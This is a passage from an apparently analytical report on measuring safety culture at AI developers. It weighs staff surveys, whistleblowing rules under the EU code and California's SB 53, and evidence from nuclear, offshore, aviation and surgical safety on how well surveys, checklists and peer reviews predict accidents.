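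One way round this is to group people by what they can do about safety rather than by team. For example, everyone whose findings could delay a release might make a group of 80, which is big enough to report on and still focuses on the people who matter most. An outside analyst who sees the raw data can also look at smaller groups privately and use the results to decide where to hold workshops. Workshops aren't anonymous, though, so a team that was afraid to fill in the survey is unlikely to speak more openly in one.

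### An outside survey of AI company staff

A company can refuse to survey its staff or keep the results private. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has tried to get around this by surveying staff directly. AIWI is a nonprofit that, according to The Information, started in Berlin to research and campaign for whistleblower protections at AI companies. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions.

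Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The survey has a core stage of about five minutes and an extended stage of about ten, both optional. It covers:

- what people know about the concerns they could raise
- what stops them from speaking up
- how concerns are evaluated
- which channels exist for disclosing them

Respondents can also book an interview.

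AIWI promises not to track internet addresses or use cookies, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. It asks people to use their own device on a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

Anonymity makes it hard for AIWI to know whether respondents really work at these companies, so it relies on four checks. It recruits through routes that give some indication of who is responding, and it looks at how people complete and move through the survey. It also includes trivial questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer, and it removes responses that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith.

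These checks should catch a bored stranger, but they would be less effective against a former employee or a company's own public relations staff, who would easily pass the insider questions. They also appear to conflict with AIWI's privacy promises. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean that it records how long people take but nothing that identifies them. AIWI would do well to clarify this, because people who are worried about their jobs read such pages closely.

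If a company helped run the survey, an outside analyst could solve the problem by sending each employee a single-use link. AIWI has no staff list, so it can't do this or calculate a response rate. People who hear about the survey and trust a whistleblowing group enough to answer may also have more complaints than their colleagues.

AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, which gives respondents one less reason to make their employer look good or bad. It also means the results will be of limited use for assessing a particular developer. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public as of early December 2026.

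AIWI's published findings come from earlier interviews. In 2025, while campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, it reported that many current and former employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One interviewee knew little about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected consequences for using an official channel, though subtler ones than being fired. AIWI had a reasonably good impression of at least one company's system.

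People who talk to a whistleblowing group are not a representative sample of staff, so the interviews cannot show how common these worries are, but they are useful for choosing survey questions. A company that says it has a whistleblowing policy would count the person who was uncomfortable asking about the procedures as covered. A survey can find such people with a plain factual question, such as "Do you know how to report a safety concern anonymously?"

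### What the EU Code and California law ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to calling for such a survey. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

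The relevant text is Measure 8.3 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, under which signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". It gives seven examples of indicators, and the fourth is that anonymous surveys find three things:

- staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks (the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced models)
- they know the channels for doing so
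- they understand the company's safety framework

These are good questions, and a short quiz could easily test the second and third, instead of having people rate themselves. But the seven items are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory can point to other indicators and never survey anyone. The measure also has no rules on how many people must answer, who should run the survey or what share of staff has to be comfortable, so the imaginary company with 600 answers could cite its 85%.

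The chapter is stricter about responsibilities than about culture. Under Measure 8.1, on who oversees and manages risk, a company is presumed to comply if it has all the arrangements described, as appropriate to its risks. Measure 8.3, on culture, has no comparable provision. The drafters may have been wise to leave culture open. Kirwan and colleagues oppose making surveys compulsory because organisations might then run them just to tick a box, and fixed criteria could have the same effect. But without such criteria, a regulator will find it hard to say that a company has failed to comply.

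Few AI developers seem to have promised such surveys. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the code. Its entries on culture mention reporting channels, protection from retaliation and safety teams, but no survey on whether staff feel able to raise concerns. The only employee survey in the comparison is xAI's, which is about future developments in AI. The comparison uses 2025 versions of the frameworks, and at least Anthropic has since replaced its own, so current promises may differ. Companies may also run surveys that their frameworks don't mention.

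California's SB 53 deals with the channels themselves. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, quote its main provisions. The strictest duty falls on large developers, which have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must give certain employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. It has to cover two kinds of report, made in good faith:

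- the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- the company has broken the state's AI transparency law

The company must also update the person every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.

These employees are those responsible for assessing or managing risk. All developers covered by the law, whatever their size, must clearly tell them their rights and must not retaliate against them for such reports. Other employees in California have the state's general protection when they report a suspected breach of the law, but SB 53 does not guarantee them the anonymous channel. A product engineer who sees something alarming may therefore have weaker rights than a risk manager at the same company.

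SB 53 makes a survey easier to write because it creates facts that staff can confirm or deny, such as whether they received a notice of their rights and whether they know how to report anonymously. It does not require a company to find out whether anyone would use the anonymous reporting channel. An analyst should report the answers of risk staff separately, since the company has more obligations to them. Asking people who made a report whether they got their monthly updates is riskier, because either answer would reveal that they had reported something, and there may be only two of them.

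### Checking the claim that 82% stay silent

In October 2026, the technology press article *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency, which found that 82% of AI workers surveyed had stayed silent on safety concerns in internal meetings. This figure would be damning if it held for the leading AI developers.

The survey question was broader than the headline, which left out capability and accuracy. Respondents said they had stayed quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. That would include someone who let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy in a sales meeting, as well as someone who kept quiet about a model that could help make weapons.

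The headline's phrase "stay quiet" also suggests a habit, but the survey asked whether workers had ever done so. According to Mousicos, 54% said it had happened more than once. If that is a share of everyone surveyed, 28% had done it only once. Most people who have worked for a few years have probably kept a worry to themselves in a meeting, so a high figure isn't surprising. Without answers to the same question from other professions, the figure is weak evidence about AI.

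"AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to bank websites. A reader needs to know how many people took part, how the agency found them, whether it confirmed their jobs and how many ignored the invitation. The survey's purpose also matters, because a marketing agency benefits when journalists repeat its number. That doesn't make the number wrong, but it is a reason to look up the method before quoting it.

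The timing of a survey can also affect its results. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes how staff at several AI companies then discussed their fears in group chats and at private dinners, and how some urged top executives to pause development. A survey of AI staff in the weeks after Coxon left would have reached them at an unusual time. The private discussions fit the idea that people tell friends things they would not say in a meeting, but the appeals to executives show that some staff also raised their concerns directly with leadership. The article's account rests on a dozen employees who were willing to talk to a reporter.

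The reasons people gave for silence deserve more attention than the 82%. The most common was fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%), followed by fear of losing equity (40%). The fear of losing equity has a precedent, because until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. An assessor could add a question about equity to any staff survey and ask to see the contracts.

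Even a survey with a clear method can mislead when it reports on single companies. Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon* reports that the workplace app Blind surveyed 1,552 professionals in India about layoffs in July 2026, and left companies with fewer than ten responses out of the company results. That minimum gives respondents some anonymity but does very little to make the results accurate. With ten randomly chosen respondents split evenly, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, and users of an app where people complain about their employers are not a random sample.

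## Whether survey and checklist scores predict accidents in other industries

Even a staff survey with a high response rate and honest answers may not help an assessor judge whether an accident is likely. To test whether scores predict accidents, researchers need many similar organisations, a score for each one, and a record of what went wrong there afterwards. AI developers are too few and too new to provide this data, but older industries can provide at least part of it.

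### Survey scores at 63 nuclear sites

Some of the best evidence that surveys work comes from US nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a summer 2010 survey of 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants. About 100 randomly chosen people at each site received an invitation, and 48% responded. The researchers kept 2,876 responses, an average of 46 per site. Two of the three researchers worked for the nuclear regulator and one for the industry body that owned the survey data.

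Staff rated 110 statements about topics such as management commitment, training and willingness to raise concerns. After collecting the answers, the researchers looked for statements that many people had skipped or that nearly repeated others, and dropped 50. They then compared each site's average score on the remaining 60 with 11 measures of its performance, in 2010 and again in 2011. The measures included unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns, inspection findings, safety complaints to the regulator, impurities in the plant's systems and injuries at work.

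They reported *correlations*, which run from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), with a minus sign if one thing falls as the other rises. Scores on a good survey should correlate negatively with problems, so the figures below leave out the minus sign.

Sites with higher scores had fewer problems in 21 of the 22 comparisons. Thirteen of the correlations were statistically significant, with sizes from 0.26 to 0.45, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Because the 11 measures overlap, these results are weaker evidence than 13 independent ones, but they would still be unlikely if the survey measured nothing.

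The 2011 results are more useful than the 2010 ones because problems in 2011 can't have affected survey answers from the year before. The 2010 figures cover the whole year, so some of the problems happened before staff answered, and people who have just been through two emergency shutdowns may well give their plant a lower rating. The overall score's average correlation was similar in both years, at 0.26 for 2010 and 0.27 for 2011. Morrow and colleagues describe the same-year relationships as stronger and more consistent, which is true when they analyse the nine parts of the survey together, but not for the overall score.

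Even the 2011 results don't show that the survey was worth running. A plant with many problems one year will probably have many the next, and a regulator could predict that from its own records. The study did not test whether adding the survey scores would improve that prediction.

The results for accidents are also weaker than those for other problems. The correlation with injuries at work was 0.01 in 2010 and 0.25 in 2011, and neither was significant. The researchers used lesser events because serious nuclear accidents are too rare to analyse.

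The survey was best at predicting safety complaints from staff to the regulator, which are much closer to what it asked about than accidents are. In 2011, its nine parts together accounted for 48% of the variation in complaints between the 63 sites. Nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15%, and the standard correction for this lowers the survey's figure to 39%. For the other ten measures that year, the corrected figure was 15% or less, and for several it was about zero.

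Scores on single parts of the survey correlated less consistently with safety measures than the total score did. Plants whose staff rated their training highly had fewer emergency shutdowns in 2010, with a correlation of 0.46, but for 2011 the correlation was only 0.09. The part on personal responsibility had little relationship with most measures, because almost everyone agreed that raising concerns was their job, and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. A survey for an AI developer should therefore cover what managers and colleagues do rather than how responsible respondents feel.

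### Did the poor climate come before the accidents?

Most studies of safety climate concern everyday injuries, such as falls and cuts. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Clarke (2006) found a correlation of 0.22 between safety climate and accidents across 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 across six that measured climate first. Christian and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of 0.39 across six studies, and Beus and colleagues (2010) found 0.24 across 11. These figures are corrected for imprecise measurement, so the correlations an assessor gets from survey scores should be somewhat lower.

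If poor scores were only a reaction to accidents, the studies that measured climate first should have found little or no link with later accidents. Clarke's comparison therefore suggests that poor scores are more than a reaction, although six studies are not many. But Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. A poor climate probably leads to some accidents, and accidents probably also make people think worse of their employer.

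Some individual studies followed workplaces over time. The table gives their results as Morrow and colleagues report them, together with their own.

| Study | Sample | When staff answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar (2000) | Work groups in one manufacturing company | Before the outcome | Climate predicted minor injuries over five months |
| Mearns and colleagues (2003) | 13 offshore oil and gas installations | Results for two periods | Expected direction, but not significant, and weaker in the second period |
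| Neal and Griffin (2006) | Work groups, followed for five years | Before the outcome | Climate did not predict next year's accidents, but safety behaviour did |
| Morrow and colleagues | 63 nuclear sites | Same year | 6 of 11 measures significant |
| Morrow and colleagues | 63 nuclear sites | Year before | 7 of 11 measures significant |

The meta-analyses found much higher correlations, 0.43 to 0.61, between safety climate and safe behaviour, but staff in those studies reported their own behaviour. Someone who wants to please their employer will say both that management cares about safety and that they always wear their helmet, which produces a correlation even if neither is true.

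Cooper (2016) is much harsher in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, calling it "fatally flawed" to use attitude surveys alone as a stand-in for safety culture. He thinks organisations should put at least 80% of their effort into management systems and the behaviour of managers. The evidence supports his claim that surveys shouldn't be used alone, but "fatally flawed" seems too strong for a method that has some predictive value. Cooper is also a safety consultant with a commercial interest in the matter.

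### What a correlation of 0.3 can and cannot do

Most of these results are somewhere around 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%

Survey scores account for 9% of the differences in safety between sites. Knowing a site's score typically reduces the error in a guess about its safety by only about 5%.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 sites, can inspect only ten, and wants to find the ten most dangerous. It has survey scores that correlate with danger at 0.3. If both the scores and the danger follow a bell curve, inspecting the ten sites with the worst scores will find about two of the ten most dangerous, compared with one on average if the regulator chose at random.

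This is an improvement because the regulator finds twice as many dangerous sites for the same cost, but it still misses eight out of ten. About three of the ten most dangerous sites would have better than average scores, which their managers could truthfully report to the press.

A correlation of 0.3 can therefore justify saying that plants with better scores tend to have fewer problems, but not that a particular plant is safe because it has a good score. Morrow and colleagues note that there is no established threshold separating a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one.

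### Good scores shortly before an accident

The Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha had a safety culture survey in 2003 and a gas blowout in November 2004. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compares the survey with two investigations of the blowout. The survey results were far more favorable to the platform than the investigators' findings.

Statoil (2005), which operated the platform, acknowledged that the Snorre organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, and that this had weakened its defences against accidents. It also listed poor planning and a weak understanding of risky operations. A safety culture survey is supposed to find out whether critical questions are welcome.

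The survey's failure to detect the trouble is partly excusable. Statoil had only taken over the platform on 1 January 2003, and by its own account it then made changes that left people unclear about their responsibilities, so some of the trouble may have started or got worse after staff filled in the survey. The investigators also knew that there had been a blowout, and warning signs are easier to find in hindsight.

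According to World Oil (2008), after the rest of the crew had left, about 35 people stayed on board and got the well back under control. They violated several safety regulations when they restored main power, then pumped drilling mud into the well until it stopped flowing. This is another problem for surveys, because one that gives a platform more points for always following the rules would have given this platform a lower score for these violations.

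A Dutch air force squadron is a similar case, with a much shorter gap between survey and accident. Researchers surveyed the squadron's helicopter crews in September 2013, and in October one of its helicopters hit a light post while taxiing. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) compare the survey results with the accident in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*. The survey had 28 items, each with five descriptions of a workplace, ranging from a very immature safety culture to a very mature one. Respondents picked the description that best fitted their squadron, without being told which was supposed to be the most mature. Of 76 pilots and crew members, 31 replied.

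The survey suggested a fairly mature culture, in which crews could make their own safety decisions and break rules for safety reasons. On the day of the accident, the crew thought their assigned parking spot was unsafe and chose another. The man directing them from the ground walked off in annoyance, and they continued without him. The co-pilot saw the light post but did not mention it because it seemed far enough away. So the crew's freedom to decide, which counted as a strength in the survey, contributed to the accident.

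The article's title claims too much, though. One accident can't show that good scores *inversely* predict safety, because that would require evidence from many squadrons that those with better scores have more accidents. The researchers themselves also matched the investigators' findings to the survey's levels, and some of the matches are doubtful. For instance, they put the co-pilot's irritation at the worst level of safety culture, but it may have been only a normal human reaction. They also changed how they scored rule breaking after seeing that the original scale didn't fit.

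Cases like these are to be expected even if surveys work. Suppose 80 platforms have good scores and a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, while 20 have bad scores and a 3% chance. Over ten years, we should expect:

- 80 × 1% × 10 = 8 accidents on platforms with good scores
- 20 × 3% × 10 = 6 accidents on platforms with bad scores

A bad score triples the risk of an accident, but most accidents happen on platforms with good scores. Someone who studied only the accidents might conclude the survey was worthless or even misleading.

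This defence explains why an accident might happen on a platform with a good culture, but the investigators found that Snorre Alpha had a poor one. If they were right, and the culture had not changed much since 2003, the survey failed to measure what it was meant to. The helicopter case is less clear, because investigators and crews may have disagreed about how much freedom a crew should have.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig received a mixed safety assessment shortly before it exploded, although it is often given as another example of a good assessment before a disaster. The rig's owner, Transocean, hired the risk management firm Lloyd's Register, whose staff visited in March 2010. The rig exploded on 20 April, killing 11 people. According to *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010), a report in The New York Times, only about half of the workers interviewed felt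 they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal. Some said that colleagues entered fake data into the company's safety reporting system. Lloyd's Register nevertheless thought the rig relatively strong in many of the basics of safety management. The rig had also gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

A reader who saw only the overall verdict would have missed the useful information in the details. Even the details were not enough to predict an explosion. Many other rigs may have had frightened workers and fake data that spring, and an assessor would need the same figures from rigs that did not explode to know how alarming these were.

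### Why questionnaires may miss the culture itself

Critics of surveys also have a theory about why surveys fail. In his thesis *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, which reprints his 2007 article on questionnaires, Guldenmund (2010) builds on Edgar Schein's model of culture as three layers. The outer layer is what a visitor can see, such as buildings, documents and behaviour. The next is *espoused values*, or what people say they believe. The innermost is *basic assumptions*, which members take so much for granted that they hardly notice them.

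Guldenmund argues that questionnaires collect espoused values, and that asking people directly about their assumptions doesn't work. For example, everyone at an AI developer might sincerely agree that safety comes before speed, while also assuming that any problem in a released model can be fixed with an update the next day. A survey would record only the agreement, even though the assumption may have more influence on what the developer releases.

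He also thinks the scores mostly reflect staff's general opinion of management. When researchers analyse which answers correlate, the largest group of related questions is usually about management or the organisation as a whole. A popular chief executive could therefore raise a company's safety climate score without changing anything about safety.

Guldenmund calls the link between climate scores and safety outcomes "far from convincing", and the results of the studies he lists vary widely. In a 1980 study, factories' climate scores had a correlation with safety inspectors' rankings of 0.9 in the chemical industry but 0.5 in textiles. In a 2001 study of road construction, none of the six parts of the survey was significantly related to how safely people worked. The nuclear study came later and is much larger than most of those on his list, so his verdict on prediction is now probably too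 negative.

Surveys could predict accidents even if his argument about layers is correct. A thermometer helps identify people who are ill without showing what is causing the fever, and a survey that measures only attitudes may be useful in the same way, as long as nobody claims that it has measured the culture.

*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen concludes that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration put a lot of effort into improvements, but a follow-up in 2011 suggested that these suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were supposed to fix.

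The other results come from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, which regularly surveys oil and gas workers. *RNNP* reports that in 2017, answers about safety culture got worse and serious injuries increased, while the indicators for major accidents improved. The regulator then sent people to interview workers and find out why. One year's figures prove little, but they suggest that survey results can move in line with everyday injuries and in the opposite direction from the risk of disasters, which are the main concern of those who assess AI developers.

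### When a completed checklist does not mean completed checks

The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. It is a list of things to do, unlike the document checklists that outsiders use to score AI developers, but hospitals also record whether they completed it, and that record can serve as a safety score.

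*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may partly reflect other changes at the hospitals, or staff knowing that researchers were studying them.

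Ontario later made hospitals use surgical checklists and publicly report how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, but the change was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives but almost certainly did not halve deaths.

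Several things could explain the difference. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and three months may be too short for people to change how they work. The eight hospitals in the first study had a team that carefully introduced the checklist, whereas many of Ontario's may have just been told to use it.

Another possibility is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, sent observers to 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital had recorded 100% compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. In the operations observed, teams never completed all 13 items, and the average was four. Teams nearly always confirmed the patient's name and discussed antibiotics, but they did each of the other checks in fewer than 60% of operations.

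If careful and careless teams all score 100% on a checklist, the score can't predict which of them will have accidents. Scores could easily become this uniform at an AI developer whose release form has a box for "safety review completed". An assessor who is shown a perfect record should ask how many of the recorded reviews anyone observed.

### What carries over to a dozen AI developers

Nobody can yet test whether survey or checklist scores predict accidents at AI developers, and it will be hard to do so for a long time. There are fewer than a dozen leading developers, and even with 12, a correlation would have to be above about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would have about a one in seven chance of detecting it with 12 companies, and would need about 85 to have a good chance. The offshore study in the table had the same problem with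 its 13 installations, although it at least had accident and incident rates to compare.

Surveying the same 12 companies every year would help less than it might seem, because a company's scores and habits in one year resemble those of the year before. There may also be no catastrophic accidents, in which case researchers couldn't test whether the scores predict them.

Zohar's study of a single manufacturing company suggests a more practical approach. A large AI developer could survey 100 of its teams and then count what went wrong in each over the next six months. Like the nuclear researchers, it would have to count minor events, such as late or skipped safety tests and withdrawn releases. The counts should come from automatic logs where possible, because a team with a poor safety climate may report fewer of its own mistakes. An outside analyst would have to hold the team scores, because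 many teams would be too small for their scores to be published.

If the survey did predict late and skipped tests, the company would have a reason to take its results seriously, but it still wouldn't know whether the survey predicted catastrophes. At the nuclear plants, scores were related in quite different ways to different kinds of problem, and the company would have to judge how skipped tests are linked to a catastrophic release.

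The nuclear survey was a research exercise, and staff had little reason to protect their plant's score. If a regulator published scores for AI developers or made licences depend on them, companies would try to raise their scores, and a correlation found in research might disappear. The risk is greater with document checklists, because a company can raise its score by adding a few sentences.

Assessors should probably trust bad results more than good ones. Staff have reasons to hide problems from a survey, including loyalty, shares in the company and fear of being identified. They have fewer reasons to invent problems, although some will have a grudge. If half of the people who test models say they are afraid to report a risk, an assessor should investigate even without knowing how well such answers predict accidents. The assessor learns much less if 95% say they are not afraid.

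Prediction also matters less for AI developers, because there are so few that a regulator can send people to all of them. In an industry with, say, 100 sites and ten inspection teams, the regulator has to choose where to send the teams, and a weak predictor is better than none.

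## Interviews and peer review in the nuclear and oil industries

Even a regulator that can inspect every site has to decide what to look at and whom to ask. US nuclear power companies have worked on this since 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident led them to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of experienced people, some on loan from other companies, to review each plant. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does the same worldwide, and INPO runs one of its four regional centres. Both are separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses US plants and checks that they obey the law.

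INPO describes its current process in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (Polich, 1991) is a more detached account by an NRC engineer who followed an INPO team around the Wisconsin plant in September 1990. It describes what the team did each day. Some details will have changed since then, but the outline matches INPO's later descriptions.

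### Two weeks at a nuclear plant

A peer review team usually has 18 to 25 people. The one at Point Beach had 22, most of whom stayed the full two weeks. Visits were still about that size decades later, when Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, told members that 20 evaluators had just spent two weeks at their plant. According to WANO's *Peer Review*, a plant should have a review every four years and a follow-up after two. In the US the follow-up is a smaller INPO visit, and weaker plants get bigger teams.

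The team compares the plant with written performance objectives in 15 areas, such as operations, maintenance and training. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, likens these objectives to a description of an ideal nuclear station. Each objective has more specific criteria. Polich explains that a plant can meet an objective without meeting all its criteria, or meet all the criteria and still fail the objective. In a document checklist, by contrast, the score is the sum of the items.

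Before the visit, evaluators read the plant's event records, completed repair requests and previous findings to plan what to watch. On site, they follow jobs from start to finish where they can, and observe how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies.

Peer reviewers don't interrupt work unless there is immediate danger. At the Point Beach nuclear plant, the review team saw workers break safety rules and depart from procedures. The team waited a day or two before telling the plant, to find out whether these were isolated lapses or habits. NRC inspectors would have spoken up at once. Waiting gives a more accurate picture of normal work, but a reviewer may watch someone take a risk and say nothing.

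The evaluators also divide the plant between them, walk through it and write each defect they see on a blue card. They then give plant staff copies of 25 to 75 cards and ask for the status of each defect within a few days. If staff have already logged a leaking valve and scheduled the repair, the plant's own checks are working. If they didn't know about most of the defects, that is a bigger problem than the defects themselves. Reviewers at an AI developer could similarly note 25 faults in its safety tests and ask which ones staff already knew about.

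Interviews with workers, supervisors and managers take place alongside the observations. This helps because an interviewer who has watched a job can ask why a worker skipped a particular step, which is hard to answer with a slogan.

### How an observation becomes a finding

Polich describes a long route from a note in the field to the final report:

1. The evaluator writes down the facts and discusses them at the evening team meeting.
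2. A lead evaluator raises the matter with a counterpart at the plant, as the view of the team and not of one person.
3. At the end of the visit, the team goes through its observations with the plant manager and leaves draft copies.
4. At INPO's headquarters, qualified colleagues and managers decide which concerns become findings. They can drop some or add others.
5. About two weeks after the visit, an INPO executive presents the findings to the company's senior managers, who can correct mistakes.
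6. The company says what it will do about each finding. If INPO accepts the response, it goes into the final report, and the company later reports on its progress.

USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial of a different timetable for INPO evaluations. The team spent a week at the plant and a week writing, and a smaller group then went back to check the findings.

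The repeated reviews protect a plant from one evaluator's mistake or bad mood, but they also give people who weren't at the evaluation several chances to soften a criticism.

INPO expects teams to look at safety culture throughout the visit and to discuss it with the company's chief executive at the end. The team gives some of its more subjective comments in conversation, to warn of problems that have not yet affected performance. The chief executive also receives an overall rating from 1 to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) calls 1 "Excellent" and defines 5 as a level at which the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced.

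The company and the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, get both the report and the rating, but the public sees neither. Other nuclear companies get only general lessons. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025) divides access the same way for new plants. The NRC can observe some reviews if the plant agrees, but Polich had to recommend that observers be allowed to read the final report. INPO does make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the company fails to report. Bradshaw's note to union members did reveal the plant's rating, which was a 2.

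A plant with a poor rating gets more visits, more help and a recovery plan, and the worst cases are placed in a category called Special Focus. If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the problem with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. The last resort is to suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, but it expected that a suspended company would struggle to get insurance.

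US plants have improved under this system. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. But regulation, training and equipment also changed over this period, and there was no group of US plants without peer review to compare against, so nobody can say how much of the improvement peer review caused.

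### Five sources, analysed one at a time

INPO treats safety culture as one subject among many, while the IAEA has a method for assessing culture itself. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) presents this method as a way for an organisation to learn about itself rather than to find faults. It combines document review, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. The IAEA's *ISCA review mission* describes an independent assessment that organisations can also request. It covers shared values and basic assumptions, which, as Guldenmund argued, questionnaires are unlikely to reach.

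Focus groups, the least familiar of the five methods, let staff talk to each other as well as to the assessor, who can hear what they all take for granted and what makes them laugh. Someone with an unpopular worry may keep quiet in a group, so assessors still need individual interviews. Guidance for NRC inspectors, who use similar methods, calls for two separate focus groups in each part of a plant where there are enough staff, and for two different assessors to observe work there. If only one group complains about a manager, the assessors know to look further before blaming the whole department.

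Assessors using the IAEA method analyse each source separately before comparing them. Suppose an interviewer has just read a survey in which 85% of staff said they feel able to raise concerns. An engineer then says, "We usually sort things out among ourselves." The interviewer may take this as a sign of good teamwork, whereas a colleague who had not seen the survey might take it as a sign that people avoid the reporting channel.

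A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a survey and a set of interviews would each miss a serious problem 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

30% × 30% = 9%

If the interviewer just adopts the survey's conclusion, the chance is still 30%, and the company has paid for interviews that added nothing. The real figure will usually lie in between, because frightened staff may hide the same problem from both the survey and the interviewer.

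Analyzing each source of evidence separately also shows where the sources disagree. A developer's policy might say that any engineer can ask for a release to be delayed, and 90% of staff might agree in a survey. But in interviews, nobody can remember anyone doing it, and at the release meeting, the chair allows two minutes for objections. Combining this evidence into one score would give a middling result and hide the most useful finding, that staff believe they can ask for a delay but nobody does.

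World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports that the IAEA also has a model of a good safety culture for its independent assessments to compare a plant with. It makes sense to describe a culture before comparing it with a model, because assessors who start with the model tend to find only what is in it.

### What interviews added at BP and DNV

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety management and culture at its five US refineries. The Baker Panel surveyed thousands of workers and interviewed hundreds of people, from hourly staff to senior executives. It also held public meetings and sent technical consultants to the refineries.

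The panel used the survey to compare refineries and types of job, and the interviews and visits to help explain the differences. In its report of January 2007, the panel concluded that three of the five refineries lacked trust and open communication between managers and workers. It also found that headquarters had sent the refineries so many well-meant initiatives that staff were overloaded, and that some operators and maintenance workers did a lot of overtime. Few surveys would include a question about whether a company has too many improvement programmes, but workers may well mention the problem when describing their working week in an interview.

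The panel also criticised BP's own safety audits. The audits relied heavily on internal auditors and mainly checked that the required management systems existed, with too little attention to whether the systems worked. BP had also taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that the risk of explosions was under control.

The Baker Panel did its work after an accident had killed 15 people, so staff had a lot to say and managers could hardly deny that there were problems. Most assessors don't have this advantage. An assessor at an AI developer that has never had a serious accident should expect less candour.

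DNV, a risk management company based in Norway, assessed its own cybersecurity culture in early 2025. *When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which covered staff in two countries. In Country 1, 174 of 258 people answered the survey (67%), and in Country 2, 34 of 113 did (30%). Average scores on the survey's nine topics were high, from 3.86 to 4.68 out of 5. The researchers, who all work for DNV, then interviewed 30 people, and the interviews changed how they interpreted several of the survey results.

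| Survey result | What interviewees said |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting was among the highest-scoring topics in both countries | Most had only ever reported suspicious emails, and were unsure how to report anything else |
| Only 30% of staff in Country 2 answered | The country had a policy against links in emails, and some staff had reported the survey invitation as a phishing attempt |
| External staff in Country 1 scored lower than permanent staff on internet use and on company policies | External staff did not always get company computers, and had limited access to training |

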